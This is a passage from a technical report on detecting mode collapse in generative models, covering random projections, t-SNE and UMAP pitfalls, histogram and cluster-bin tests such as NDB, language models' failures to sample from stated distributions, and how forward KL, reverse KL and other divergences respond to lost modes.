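The model misses half of the target, yet in both distributions each coordinate is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. In a plot of any two coordinates, each of the four sign combinations has a quarter of the samples in both distributions. The means and covariances are also identical, so a score that uses only those, such as the Fréchet distance, is zero.

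PCA doesn't help much either. The variance is the same in every direction, so chance differences in the sample determine which plane it picks.

The diagonal (1, 1, 1) exposes the loss. A sample's position along it depends on the sum of its coordinates.

| Sum of coordinates | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Model | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

The target has four groups along this line and the model has two. In three dimensions, the collapse is easy to find by rotating the plot on a screen, because most tilted views show it.

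The same construction works in any number of dimensions, and the missing clusters become harder to detect as the number increases. With ten coordinates the cube has 1,024 corners, and a model that keeps only the 512 whose coordinates multiply to +1 matches the target in every view of up to nine coordinates. In high enough dimensions, even projecting onto the diagonal doesn't reveal the missing clusters. The target's groups along the diagonal are 2/√d apart in d dimensions. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, then at 400 dimensions neighbouring groups are only one standard deviation apart in the target and two in the model, so both projections look like smooth bell curves with the same centre and width.

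### Why most projections look like bell curves

The blurring is an instance of a theorem that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, gives a precise statement. Take n points in d dimensions, choose a direction at random, and record each point's position along it. As n and d grow, the distribution of these positions approaches a Gaussian with variance σ² for nearly every direction, provided that two conditions hold:

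- nearly all the points have a squared length close to σ²d;
- nearly all pairs of points are close to perpendicular, meaning that their inner product is small compared with d.

A fixed point's position along a random direction is approximately Gaussian, with variance equal to the point's squared length divided by the dimension d. If two points are nearly perpendicular, their positions are nearly independent. So if a large set of points have similar lengths and most pairs are nearly perpendicular, their positions along that direction look like independent draws from one Gaussian, whatever structure the set has in the full space. The corners of a cube meet both conditions, as Meckes notes, and so does the half of them that the collapsed model keeps.

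In *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011), Dümbgen and Zerial proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the result also holds for two-dimensional views. If the points' lengths vary, the typical view is a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. They warn against concluding that high-dimensional data are Gaussian because several projections look that way. Similar caution is needed when looking for collapse, because two samples can look alike in many random views and still come from very different distributions.

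Random views do retain overall spread, because the width of the bell curve depends on how far the points lie from the mean. If a model's samples all lie too close to the mean, its cloud is too narrow in nearly every view. But random views don't show a loss of structure that leaves the overall spread unchanged.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, illustrate how a random two-dimensional view can make non-Gaussian data look Gaussian. They plot such a view of the 1,001 corners of a simplex (the counterpart of a triangle) in 1,000 dimensions beside 1,001 Gaussian draws and ask the reader which is which. Random views of three real datasets (images of handwritten 1s, news articles about Canada and recordings of the sound "s") also looked like Gaussian mixtures. PCA views of the same datasets did not, so a plane chosen for its variance can show structure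 that is hidden in a random plane.

Dasgupta and colleagues also describe the main exception, which is that a typical random projection keeps two clusters separate if they start far enough apart. The distance required grows with the dimension. Suppose two equal clusters in 1,000 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 20 apart. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks the gap by a factor of about √1,000, to roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so the clusters merge. PCA finds them easily, because the variance along the line between their centres is 101, against 1 in any perpendicular direction.

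Trying more random directions is a poor remedy. Meckes derived a lower limit on the expected number of tries before one view departs from a Gaussian by a given amount, and this limit grows exponentially with dimension. Its constants are so small that it is of no practical use in feature spaces of ordinary size, but it shows that the search gets harder as dimension grows.

### What a t-SNE map cannot establish

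t-SNE maps often contain sharply separated clusters. Earlier theory showed that if the data form round, well-separated clusters, the map shows clusters too. Bergam and colleagues studied the converse, whether clusters on the map imply clusters in the data.

The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. For each point, a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the average over all points ranges from −1 to 1. Scores near 1 mean the clusters are tight and far apart, and scores near 0 mean there is almost no separation.

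Their first result is that for any data set, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another data set whose silhouette score is smaller by that factor and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps at every perplexity. In the proof, they add the same constant C to every squared distance, which multiplies each similarity in step 1 by exp(−C/(2σᵢ²)). This multiplier is the same for all of point i's neighbours, so it cancels when the similarities are scaled to add up to 1.

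Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 100 between points in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 10, and the silhouette score is 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.499 and lowers the score to about 0.005, but t-SNE still produces the same map. Such a change can come from independent noise in many extra dimensions, which adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

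Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset for a real set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were far less separated than the real ones, but the two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so each point had the same nearest neighbours. They also took 200 points that were all equally far from one another and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the change, t-SNE produced very different pictures.

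Their second theorem concerns outliers, measured by the gap between a point and the rest of the data, divided by the width of the rest. However extreme an outlier is in the original data, a finished t-SNE map of a large data set cannot show a gap of more than about 3.3 widths, and in practice the maps seldom showed one above 0.2. In a data set of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the other transactions. A t-SNE map could likewise place a generator's wildly wrong samples inside clusters of real data.

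A map can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA view hardly changed. A generator that averages several modes puts its samples in a similar position, so pooling them with real data in one map could erase the real clusters. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still distort its clusters.

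t-SNE can also miss clusters without any interference. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) collected five real data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show. Changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not help on the three smallest. Better optimisers often improved the match between similarities in the data and similarities in the plot without making the clusters any clearer.

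### How people read these maps

Jeon and colleagues selected 136 papers that used dimensionality reduction for visual analysis from 312 candidates in visualisation journals and conferences. They sorted the purposes of the plots into seven tasks and checked each against earlier benchmarks and user studies. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for three of the tasks, which were finding a point's neighbours, outliers and clusters. They judged them unsuitable for assessing the distance between points, the distance between clusters, the separation of labelled classes or the density of clusters. In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of technique.

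A t-SNE or UMAP map may therefore help to find a dropped mode, because that involves finding clusters. It is less suited to detecting shrinkage, which involves density, because these maps do not preserve density. The theorem on outliers also casts doubt on outlier detection, one of the three approved tasks. The review relied on studies in which outliers were visible, but Bergam and colleagues give cases in which t-SNE absorbs them, so a map without outliers is not good evidence that the data has none.

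Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these techniques and eight who study them. They attribute the misuse mainly to limited knowledge. Several users considered t-SNE and UMAP "immune to criticism". Alternatives such as densMAP and UMATO preserve density and distance better. Another common recommendation is to start the optimisation from a PCA layout, because the starting positions strongly affect the result.

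### A shrinking model with a steady map

*Manifold Percolation* (Tong, 2025) reports a collapse during training that a UMAP plot hid. The paper measures how much space a set of samples occupies by linking every pair closer than a threshold distance and raising the threshold until the largest linked group contains half the samples. The *percolation shift* is the final threshold for the model's samples minus the one for an equal number of real samples, with distances computed in the features of a pretrained image network. A negative shift suggests that the model's samples occupy too little space.

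UMAP plots of a diffusion model seemed to show its samples settling onto the real data between epochs 60 and 300. The plot at epoch 300 looked as good as the one at epoch 100, even though the shift had reached −1.12. Tong's explanation is that UMAP evens out density, which expands a shrunken cloud of samples until it fills the plot. FID improved from 25.74 to 25.02 between epochs 180 and 270, even though the shift fell from −0.19 to −1.15. With longer training FID worsened too, reaching 39.58 at epoch 900, when the shift was −2.89.

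The evidence is slight. The comparison comes from one author and covers two checkpoints of one baseline model, with no repeated runs. It includes no null comparison, so the noise levels for the changes in FID and shift are unknown.

The measure can also mislead here, because its theory assumes that the data form one connected region. On the ring, no cluster has half of the target's samples, so the threshold has to be large enough to bridge the gaps between clusters. Model B's narrower clusters leave wider gaps, and with 1,000 samples the threshold rises from about 1.0 to about 1.3. The shift would therefore be positive, although shrinkage is supposed to make it negative. Model A's threshold would barely change. The study adds a plausible example of the fault expected from UMAP's construction, and the explanation for that fault does not depend on the exact value of the shift.

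### Drawing a fair plot

Scatter plots are still the quickest way to catch large faults, such as a missing class, many duplicates, features on the wrong scale, or a cluster of generated samples with no real samples nearby. They also help you decide what to count next.

For a fair comparison, the evaluator plots equal numbers of real and generated samples in separate panels with identical axes, dot size and transparency. With PCA, it is best to compute the directions from one half of the reference sample and plot the other half, so that the plotted real points don't influence the choice of directions. Later pairs of components are also worth plotting, since a collapse may appear only in directions of modest variance. For t-SNE or UMAP, several runs with different starting positions and neighbourhood sizes show which features of the map are stable, though a stable feature can still be misleading.

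A second panel of real data, plotted in the same format, provides a visual null comparison. To turn this into a test, the evaluator can hide the model's panel among 19 panels of fresh real data, all in the same projection, and ask a colleague who has not seen any of them to pick the odd one out. If the model were perfect, the colleague would pick its panel one time in 20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

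When a patch of the plot has real dots but no generated ones, the evaluator should look at the real samples there to find what they have in common. If they are all pictures of dogs in snow, for example, the evaluator should then count how many generated images show a dog in snow.

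## Counting with histograms: single variables, classes and clusters

Once a plot suggests that a kind of sample is missing, such as dogs in snow, a histogram can show how much is missing. It gives the share of samples in each bin for the model and the reference sample.

### One variable at a time

The simplest histogram covers one quantity, such as an image's brightness, the length of an answer or one column of a table. The two samples need the same bin edges, and if their sizes differ, the histogram should show proportions instead of counts.

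Narrow bins make a histogram noisy. If a bin has probability p, its count from n independent samples has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). With 1,000 samples in ten equally likely bins, each count averages 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. With 100 equally likely bins, the average falls to 10 and the standard deviation to 3.1, so even a perfect model's histogram has spikes and dips.

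Wide bins can hide shrinkage within a cluster. A popular rule from Freedman and Diaconis sets the bin width to twice the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the data) divided by the cube root of the number of samples. If one of the ring's clusters is centred at (2, 0), the middle half of the horizontal coordinates of 1,000 target samples runs from about −1.41 to 1.41. The rule then gives a width of 0.57, almost six times a cluster's standard deviation. A bin of that width centred on the cluster contains 99.5% of the target's samples there and practically all of model B's, so the histogram doesn't show the shrinkage. With a width of 0.1, the central bin contains 38% of the target's cluster and 68% of model B's. Drawing the histogram at several widths guards against both errors.

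Histograms of single columns have revealed collapse in synthetic tables. *SOS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2022) introduces a generator that adds artificial rows for rare classes and compares it with CTGAN, a GAN for tables with features meant to prevent collapse. In a table of surgical patients, CTGAN's histogram of body-mass index did not match the real one. The paper attributes this to mode collapse, with some ranges of values sampled more often than others, which this report calls misweighting. In a table of Australian weather records, CTGAN's temperatures had three peaks instead of the single peak in the real data.

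The usual test of synthetic rows did not reveal a problem, since classifiers scored 0.701 on the surgical table when trained with CTGAN's extra rows and 0.687 without them. However, Kim and colleagues showed histograms for only two columns, gave no null comparison, and had built the competing model.

Generated rows can differ from the target even when the histogram of every column matches. Suppose half the patients in a table smoke, half have high blood pressure, and the four combinations are equally common. A model that produces only smokers with high blood pressure and non-smokers without it misses half of the target, yet both column histograms match. Counting the two columns jointly reveals the loss. Pairwise counts can also fail, as in the cube example, where the model matched the target on every pair of coordinates but missed half of it.

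### Why grids fail in high dimensions

Binning all the variables jointly on a grid is the obvious remedy, and it works in two dimensions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (*Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2017) trained GANs on eight clusters arranged in a circle and measured the distance between histograms of 10,000 generated points and the target's histogram.

Ten bins per axis make 100 cells in two dimensions and 100,000 in five. A sample of 50,000 images must leave at least half of the five-dimensional cells empty. If the target were spread evenly over the cells, the sample would leave about 61% of them empty, and about 61% of a second sample would fall in cells that the first had missed. Comparing two sets of real images this way would therefore seem to show severe mode dropping.

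Real data concentrate in fewer cells, but the number of cells grows too fast with dimension for this to help much. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so even two bins per value would give 2¹²²⁸⁸ cells. Richardson and Weiss (2018) pointed out in *On GANs and GMMs* that a randomly chosen cell of a uniform grid in high dimensions is almost always empty. Useful bins have to be based on the data, using either known classes or clusters.

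### Predicted classes

If the data have named classes, a classifier trained on real examples can sort the generated samples into them. The stacked-digit test, a standard benchmark for GANs in the late 2010s, works this way. Each image contains three digits, one per colour channel, so there are 1,000 possible combinations. A classifier identifies the digits in each generated image, and the evaluator counts how many combinations appear at least once.

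In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a plain GAN reached on average 133 of the 1,000 combinations, while PacGAN and the paper's own method reached all of them. A variant of the paper's method reached 996, but its reverse KL divergence, which also reflects the proportions, was 0.17, compared with 0.06 for PacGAN. On CIFAR-10, every method reached all ten classes, although FID ranged from 18.0 to 34.2.

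A class count also does not detect a loss of variety within a class. A program that stored one picture of each digit and stacked three of them at random would produce all 1,000 combinations in the right proportions from only ten different pictures.

Classifier errors can hide dropped modes too. Suppose a model never produces a 7, so it can make only 729 of the combinations, and the classifier misreads 1% of digits, with each wrong answer equally likely. In 10,000 images, the classifier would misread about 300 digits, about 33 of them as 7s. The count would then include about 30 combinations that the model never produced. Removing the 7s from real data and repeating the count shows how large this effect is for a given classifier.

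An evaluator can study variation within classes by measuring other properties of the samples. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2019) provides software that measures a handwritten digit's stroke length, stroke thickness, width, height and slant. The paper plots histograms of these measurements for real test images and for 10,000 samples from each of three models. Samples from two of the models, which generate each image from 64 random numbers, looked about as varied as the real data. Samples from the third, a GAN that uses only two random numbers, were concentrated in parts of the range. A permutation-free kernel test on all the measurements together gave consistent results, with p-values of 0.31 and 0.19 for the first two models and below 0.0001 for the third.

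Those histograms pool all ten digits, so a narrow histogram could also mean that the model generates too many 1s, which are narrower than other digits and have shorter strokes. Drawing a separate histogram for each digit distinguishes this misweighting from shrinkage.

### Clusters as bins

Many data sets have no classes, or have classes too broad to be useful. Richardson and Weiss proposed using clusters found in the reference sample as bins and counting those where the two samples differ. Their score is the *number of statistically different bins*, or NDB. With m real and n generated samples, the procedure is:

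1. Run k-means clustering on the reference sample. This places K centres and adjusts them until each lies at the mean of the samples closest to it.
2. Assign every real and generated sample to its nearest centre. Each centre's region is one bin.
3. For each bin, find the share p̂ of the real samples, the share q̂ of the generated samples, and the share r of the two samples pooled.
4. Compute z = (p̂ − q̂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/m + 1/n)). At the 5% level, the bin counts as different if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.
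5. Report the number of different bins, or divide it by K. If P and Q are the same distribution, about 5% of the bins should differ.

On the ring, with eight bins and 1,000 samples on each side, z is about 5.9 for each of the seven clusters that model C undersamples and about −24 for the one it oversamples, so all eight bins differ. For model A, z is about 11.5 for the two empty clusters and −2.6 for the other six. The test will usually flag about three-quarters of those six, for a total of six or seven. NDB counts how many bins differ, not by how much, so the two totals are close even though model C's missing mass is more than twice model A's. Computing the missing mass from the same bins takes one more line of code.

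Model B puts the right share of samples in every bin, so it passes the test. Raising K to give two to four bins per cluster typically doesn't help, because the boundaries meet at the cluster's centre and narrowing the cluster leaves each bin's share unchanged. With about eight bins per cluster, one bin usually lies in the middle of the cluster, so model B's samples pile up there and the test can detect the shrinkage.

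Richardson and Weiss applied the test to 20,000 samples from each of several models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The table shows the share of bins that differed from the training images.

| | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Held-out test images | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
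| WGAN-GP | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| DCGAN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| BEGAN | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The last three models are GANs. The training images score below the theoretical 0.05 because they are also in the reference sample. Held-out images, which score above it, are the fairer baseline. The mixture of Gaussians, a much simpler model with blurrier images, came closest to that baseline.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked whether the mixture model did well because its training optimises something like the pixel distance that defines the bins. The concern is reasonable, especially since Richardson and Weiss also started the mixture model's training from k-means clusters. They found that other starting points made its score slightly worse, though still better than most GANs', and that another clustering method gave consistent results. Both checks still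 used pixels, so repeating the test in the features of a pretrained network would address the objection more directly, though it would raise the usual concerns about the choice of encoder. The method also works for other kinds of data. *GANSynth* (2019), a study of generated musical notes, used 50 clusters of spectrograms.

To show that the test detects a known fault, Richardson and Weiss removed every 9 from a set of real handwritten digits, as described on the page for their code, *gans n gmms*. They used a stricter threshold of three standard errors. Eleven bins differed, including all those that corresponded to 9s. No bins differed for an intact random split of the same data, and four differed for the official test set, which has digits by different writers. Removing a whole class is a large collapse, so the result is weak evidence that the test detects subtler ones.

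An NDB score depends on the sample size. If a bin holds 1.0% of the target and 1.1% of the model's samples, z typically has a magnitude of about 1 with 20,000 samples on each side and about 3 with 200,000. The difference would usually be significant only with the larger samples, so NDB scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes.

Individual bins are often more informative than the total. Richardson and Weiss displayed the faces in bins where BEGAN produced too many or too few images, and found that the bins reflected features such as sunglasses, hats, colours and pose. An evaluator can inspect bins in the same way to see what a model is missing.

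### The upward bias of binned scores

A KL divergence computed from bins is biased upward. (The next section defines KL; here it is enough that it is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.) Suppose the target shares p are known and a perfect model supplies n samples, which land in K bins with observed shares q̂. When q̂ is close to p, the divergence of the observed shares from the target is approximately

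½ Σ (q̂ − p)² / p, summed over the bins.

The expected value of (q̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so each bin adds (1 − p)/(2n) on average. The K bins together add

(K − 1)/(2n).

For K = 1,000 and n = 2,500, as in a small stacked-digit test, this is about 0.2 nats (the unit of KL when it uses natural logarithms), even with no collapse. The approximation is slightly low with so few samples per bin, and the exact average is about 0.22 nats.

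The bias can reverse a ranking. A model that drops 100 of 1,000 equal modes and spreads its samples evenly over the rest has a true reverse KL of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. With 25,000 samples it would score about 0.12, which is better than a perfect model would score with 2,500. PacGAN's score of 0.06 on the stacked digits is about what a perfect model would get with 8,300 samples, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the sample size.

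Other binned scores share the problem. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the bins are the modes, it equals the missing mass M. If a perfect random number generator draws 100 integers uniformly from 1 to 100, about 37 of the 100 possible values will not appear, and the total variation distance from uniform will average 0.37. Simulating many samples of the same size from the known target gives the right baseline for any of these scores.

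### Language models with a known answer distribution

When a prompt asks for a die roll, a random integer or an answer with stated odds, the evaluator already knows the target distribution and needs no reference sample. The evaluator sends the same prompt many times and compares the histogram of answers with that distribution.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) counted the answers from 200 separate calls per target to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the prompt specified answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model always answered A. When it specified options 1 and 5 with equal probability and nothing in between, the model always chose option 1. Asked for a uniform integer from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, its most common answer became 37, in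 52% of calls.

Newer models have also failed such tests. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. The models generated 1,000 numbers both in one long response and in 1,000 separate calls. In one response, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best passed on 40%. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

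With 1,000 samples, even a small deviation can fail a test, but many of these deviations were large. For a variable that should equal 1 with probability 0.7, eight of the 11 models were about 0.3 from the target when sampled in separate calls, as far off as a model that always answers 1. Within a single response, a model can balance later numbers against earlier ones, so its histogram can look right even though the draws are not independent. Separate calls are the relevant test for applications that ask for one answer at a time.

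The same study found all three kinds of collapse in ordinary text. The researchers asked six models for 1,000 image prompts, each describing a person in a coat, and specified the proportions for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. The table shows some results for two models.

| | Target | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 31.7% |
| Hispanic people | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
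| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Green coats | 14.3% | 54% | 96% |

GPT-4o left out Hispanic people entirely and gave the wrong proportion of men, and both models shrank the range of heights. A diversity score alone could miss some of these faults, because a model can give varied answers in the wrong proportions. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of repeated outputs, therefore tests both whether answers vary and whether they match a target distribution.

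Jang and colleagues found that a model could describe a distribution that it failed to sample from. When they asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities, the average total variation distance over five tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The prompt already states the probabilities in most of those tasks, which makes the result less impressive. Their test on 100 opinion-survey questions is better evidence, since the model had to supply the proportions itself. Asking once for the distribution of answers gave a distance of 0.22 from the real survey results, while simulating 100 respondents one at a time gave 0.46.

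Asking the model to reason first doesn't reliably help. In one answer logged by *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama-3.1 was supposed to return 1 with probability 0.75. It proposed flipping a fair coin three times and returning 0 only if all three landed heads, which would give 1 with probability 0.875. It then made up the flips. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead has the model write a random string and compute its answer from it, which brought answer frequencies close to the target, particularly with highly capable models. Because a histogram of answers depends on the prompt as well as the model, the evaluator should use the application's prompt.

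Short answers don't require sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that a model gives each integer from 1 to N when asked for a random one. For each common spelling of an integer, the method multiplies the probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of 1 would include the probability of 17. The method then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all valid answers add up to 1.

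Ansari compared 15 open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. For integers from 1 to 30, all 15 moved further from uniform. The total variation distance from uniform rose from 0.063 to 0.520 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for Gemma-3-4b, which put almost all of its probability on 17. The histograms also show which answers disappear. For the range 1 to 100, the median tuned model gave multiples of 10 almost none of the probability they would have under a uniform distribution, while the median base model gave them 92% of it.

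Jang and colleagues found the same direction of change in three model families. One was Mistral, which its developers describe as tuned on worked examples without reinforcement learning. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that diversity can fall before reinforcement learning starts.

As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from one small model. The sampled distance was 0.728 and the computed distance was 0.708, which Ansari attributes to the upward bias of sampled distances. The computation requires access to the model's token probabilities and a list of possible answers short enough to score one by one, so it works for dice rolls and integers but not for stories.

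## Computing divergences: which direction notices a lost mode

Binned scores, such as the reverse KL used in the stacked-digit test, reduce a histogram to one number. Some of these scores change much more than others when a mode is lost, so the choice of score can determine whether an evaluator notices the loss.

### Five measures of difference

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the target P and the model Q assign to x. For continuous data, p and q are densities, and integrals replace the sums. Logarithms are natural, so divergences are in nats.

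- *Forward KL*, KL(P||Q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), is an average over real data. It grows when the model gives real items too little probability.
- *Reverse KL*, KL(Q||P) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), is the same average over the model's own samples. It grows when the model produces items that are rare in the target.
- *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, ½ KL(P||(P+Q)/2) + ½ KL(Q||(P+Q)/2), compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. It cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693.
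- *Total variation distance*, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn Q into P. It runs from 0 to 1.
- *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far that probability has to move. W₁ is the smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖ over all ways of matching the mass of P to the mass of Q.

The first four depend only on the two probabilities at each point, so they are the same whether a dropped mode lies close to a surviving one or far away, as long as the modes do not overlap. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the modes are.

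Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why the two KL directions differ. Where real data are common and q(x) approaches zero, the term p ln(p/q) grows without limit, so forward KL heavily penalizes uncovered data. Where the model generates samples but p(x) approaches zero, the same term vanishes. Suppose a model scatters 20% of its samples over the empty middle of the ring and is otherwise perfect. Its forward KL is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, while its reverse KL is enormous.

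Reverse KL has the opposite weakness. *CoDMD* (2026), a method for training fast video generators to imitate slower ones, shows that when a target's modes don't overlap, a model that reproduces one mode of weight π perfectly and produces nothing else has a reverse KL of exactly −ln π. A model that produced a single cluster of the ring would therefore score only −ln 0.125, or 2.08. If a model can fit just one mode, it gets the lowest reverse KL by fitting the heaviest.

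### The ring models, scored

In the table, the scores of models A and C come from their cluster weights. Model B scores zero on weights, so its entries compare cluster shapes instead.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (drops two clusters) | infinite | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Model B (halves the width) | 1.614 | 0.636 | 0.173 | 0.472 | 0.06 |
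| Model C (overweights one cluster) | 0.596 | 0.751 | 0.156 | 0.525 | about 1.5 |

Model A overweights every cluster it reaches by the same factor, 4/3, so its reverse KL is ln(4/3) = 0.288. This equals −ln 0.75, where 0.75 is the share of the target that A keeps. A's forward KL contains the term 0.125 × ln(0.125/0) twice, which makes it infinite. Gaussian tails never reach zero, though, so the forward KL between the continuous distributions is finite, between about 26 and 29 nats depending on which two clusters are missing.

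For model C, forward KL is 0.125 × ln(0.125/0.65) for the oversampled cluster plus 7 × 0.125 × ln(0.125/0.05) for the other seven, or −0.206 + 0.802 = 0.596 nats.

For model B, suppose each cluster's width is s times what it should be, in d dimensions. Then

forward KL = d × (ln s + 1/(2s²) − ½), and reverse KL = d × (−ln s + s²/2 − ½).

With s = ½ and d = 2, these give 1.614 and 0.636.

Model A is worst by forward KL but best by reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation. Model B is worst by Jensen–Shannon but best by W₁, where it is nearly perfect because its samples are misplaced by only a few hundredths of a unit. Model C is worst on three columns but best by forward KL. An evaluator who wants to catch lost modes should therefore compute forward KL, because reverse KL alone would favor Model A, which lost them.

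No single column identifies the fault either. A total variation of 0.5 could mean shrinkage, misweighting, or the loss of half the modes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows the same problem with FID. Two GANs trained on handwritten digits scored 32 and 29, but one produced realistic images of only some digits and the other produced poor images of all of them. The two KL directions are more informative together. A huge forward KL with a small reverse KL, as for model A, suggests dropped modes.

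### Held-out likelihood

Forward KL looks impossible to compute for real data, because p(x) is unknown. Splitting the logarithm separates the unknown part:

KL(P||Q) = −(average of ln q(x) over real data) − H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of the target, a fixed number that doesn't depend on the model. The first term is the negative log-likelihood, and estimating it takes only held-out real items and a model that can report its own density. Held-out log-likelihood is therefore forward KL with the sign reversed, plus a constant.

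The constant is unknown, but it cancels when two models are compared on the same data. Gao, Sun and Su (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, prove that KL is the only measure in a broad family (the f-divergences, which include Jensen–Shannon and total variation) for which the constant cancels. They compute ln q₁(x) − ln q₂(x) for each held-out item and average the differences. The spread of the differences gives a confidence interval. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model run with 100 denoising steps was better than the same model run with 50 by 17.02 nats per image, with a 90% interval from 16.63 to 17.40. The interval for the difference in KID, a kernel-based score, included zero.

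Held-out likelihood is poor at detecting misweighted modes, and even a dropped mode if the mode is small and the model still gives it a trace of density. Suppose a model gives a mode of weight 0.01 only half its share. The log-likelihood of each real item from that mode falls by ln 2, which lowers the average by 0.01 × 0.693, or about 0.007 nats. The freed probability goes to the other modes and offsets most of this, so the net drop is about 0.002 nats. If the model produces the mode a thousand times too rarely, which in practice means never, the net drop is still only about 0.06 nats. The drop has no upper limit, but it grows with the logarithm of the shortage. All of these amounts are too small to notice next to the 17-nat difference between two step counts of the same diffusion model.

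Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) gave the classic extreme case in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. A mixture draws from a good model p 1% of the time and from pure noise the other 99%. Its density is at least 0.01 × p(x) everywhere, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than that of p. This is a small loss, because the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on small CIFAR-10 images. The same bound holds if the noise is replaced with one endlessly repeated picture, so a model can produce the same picture 99 times in 100 and lose almost no log-likelihood.

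The forward KL from shrinkage, in contrast, grows with dimension. Halving the width of every cluster adds 0.807 nats per dimension, or 81 nats in 100 dimensions, while wrong mode weights add the same amount in any number of dimensions. In high dimensions, differences in likelihood therefore mostly reflect how well each model fits the detail inside the modes.

GANs do not provide a density, so evaluators once estimated one by placing a small Gaussian on each generated sample and averaging them, a method called *Parzen windows*. Theis and colleagues found that the method does not even rank models reliably. On handwritten digits, it gave samples from the true distribution a log-likelihood of 243 nats and gave a simple model built with k-means clustering a higher one, 313. Parzen estimates in older papers are therefore weak evidence about coverage.

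### When the samples don't overlap

Without a density, the evaluator has two finite sets of points. In continuous data no generated point coincides with a real one, so the two sets do not overlap. Total variation computed directly from the points is then 1, Jensen–Shannon is ln 2 and both KLs are infinite, whether the model is perfect or has collapsed.

More data would not always help. Images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, and so do the outputs of a generator that starts from a short list of random numbers. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if two such surfaces don't line up perfectly, Jensen–Shannon is exactly ln 2 and both KLs are infinite, even when the surfaces are arbitrarily close. They also trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator each time, and trained a discriminator from scratch. It soon separated real from generated images almost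 without error, even for the 25-epoch generator, whose images looked very good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the score therefore stays flat while the generator moves closer to the data.

A common repair is to put the samples in bins and add a small constant to the empty ones. That makes forward KL finite but arbitrary. Model A scores 2.7 nats if the constant is 10⁻⁶ and 5.0 if it is 10⁻¹⁰. (Binning also biases KL upward, as the section on histograms explained.)

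*Nearest-neighbour estimators* avoid bins by using distances as a stand-in for density. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) gives the standard form. For each of N real points, let ρ be the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour and ν the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among M generated points. Then, for large samples,

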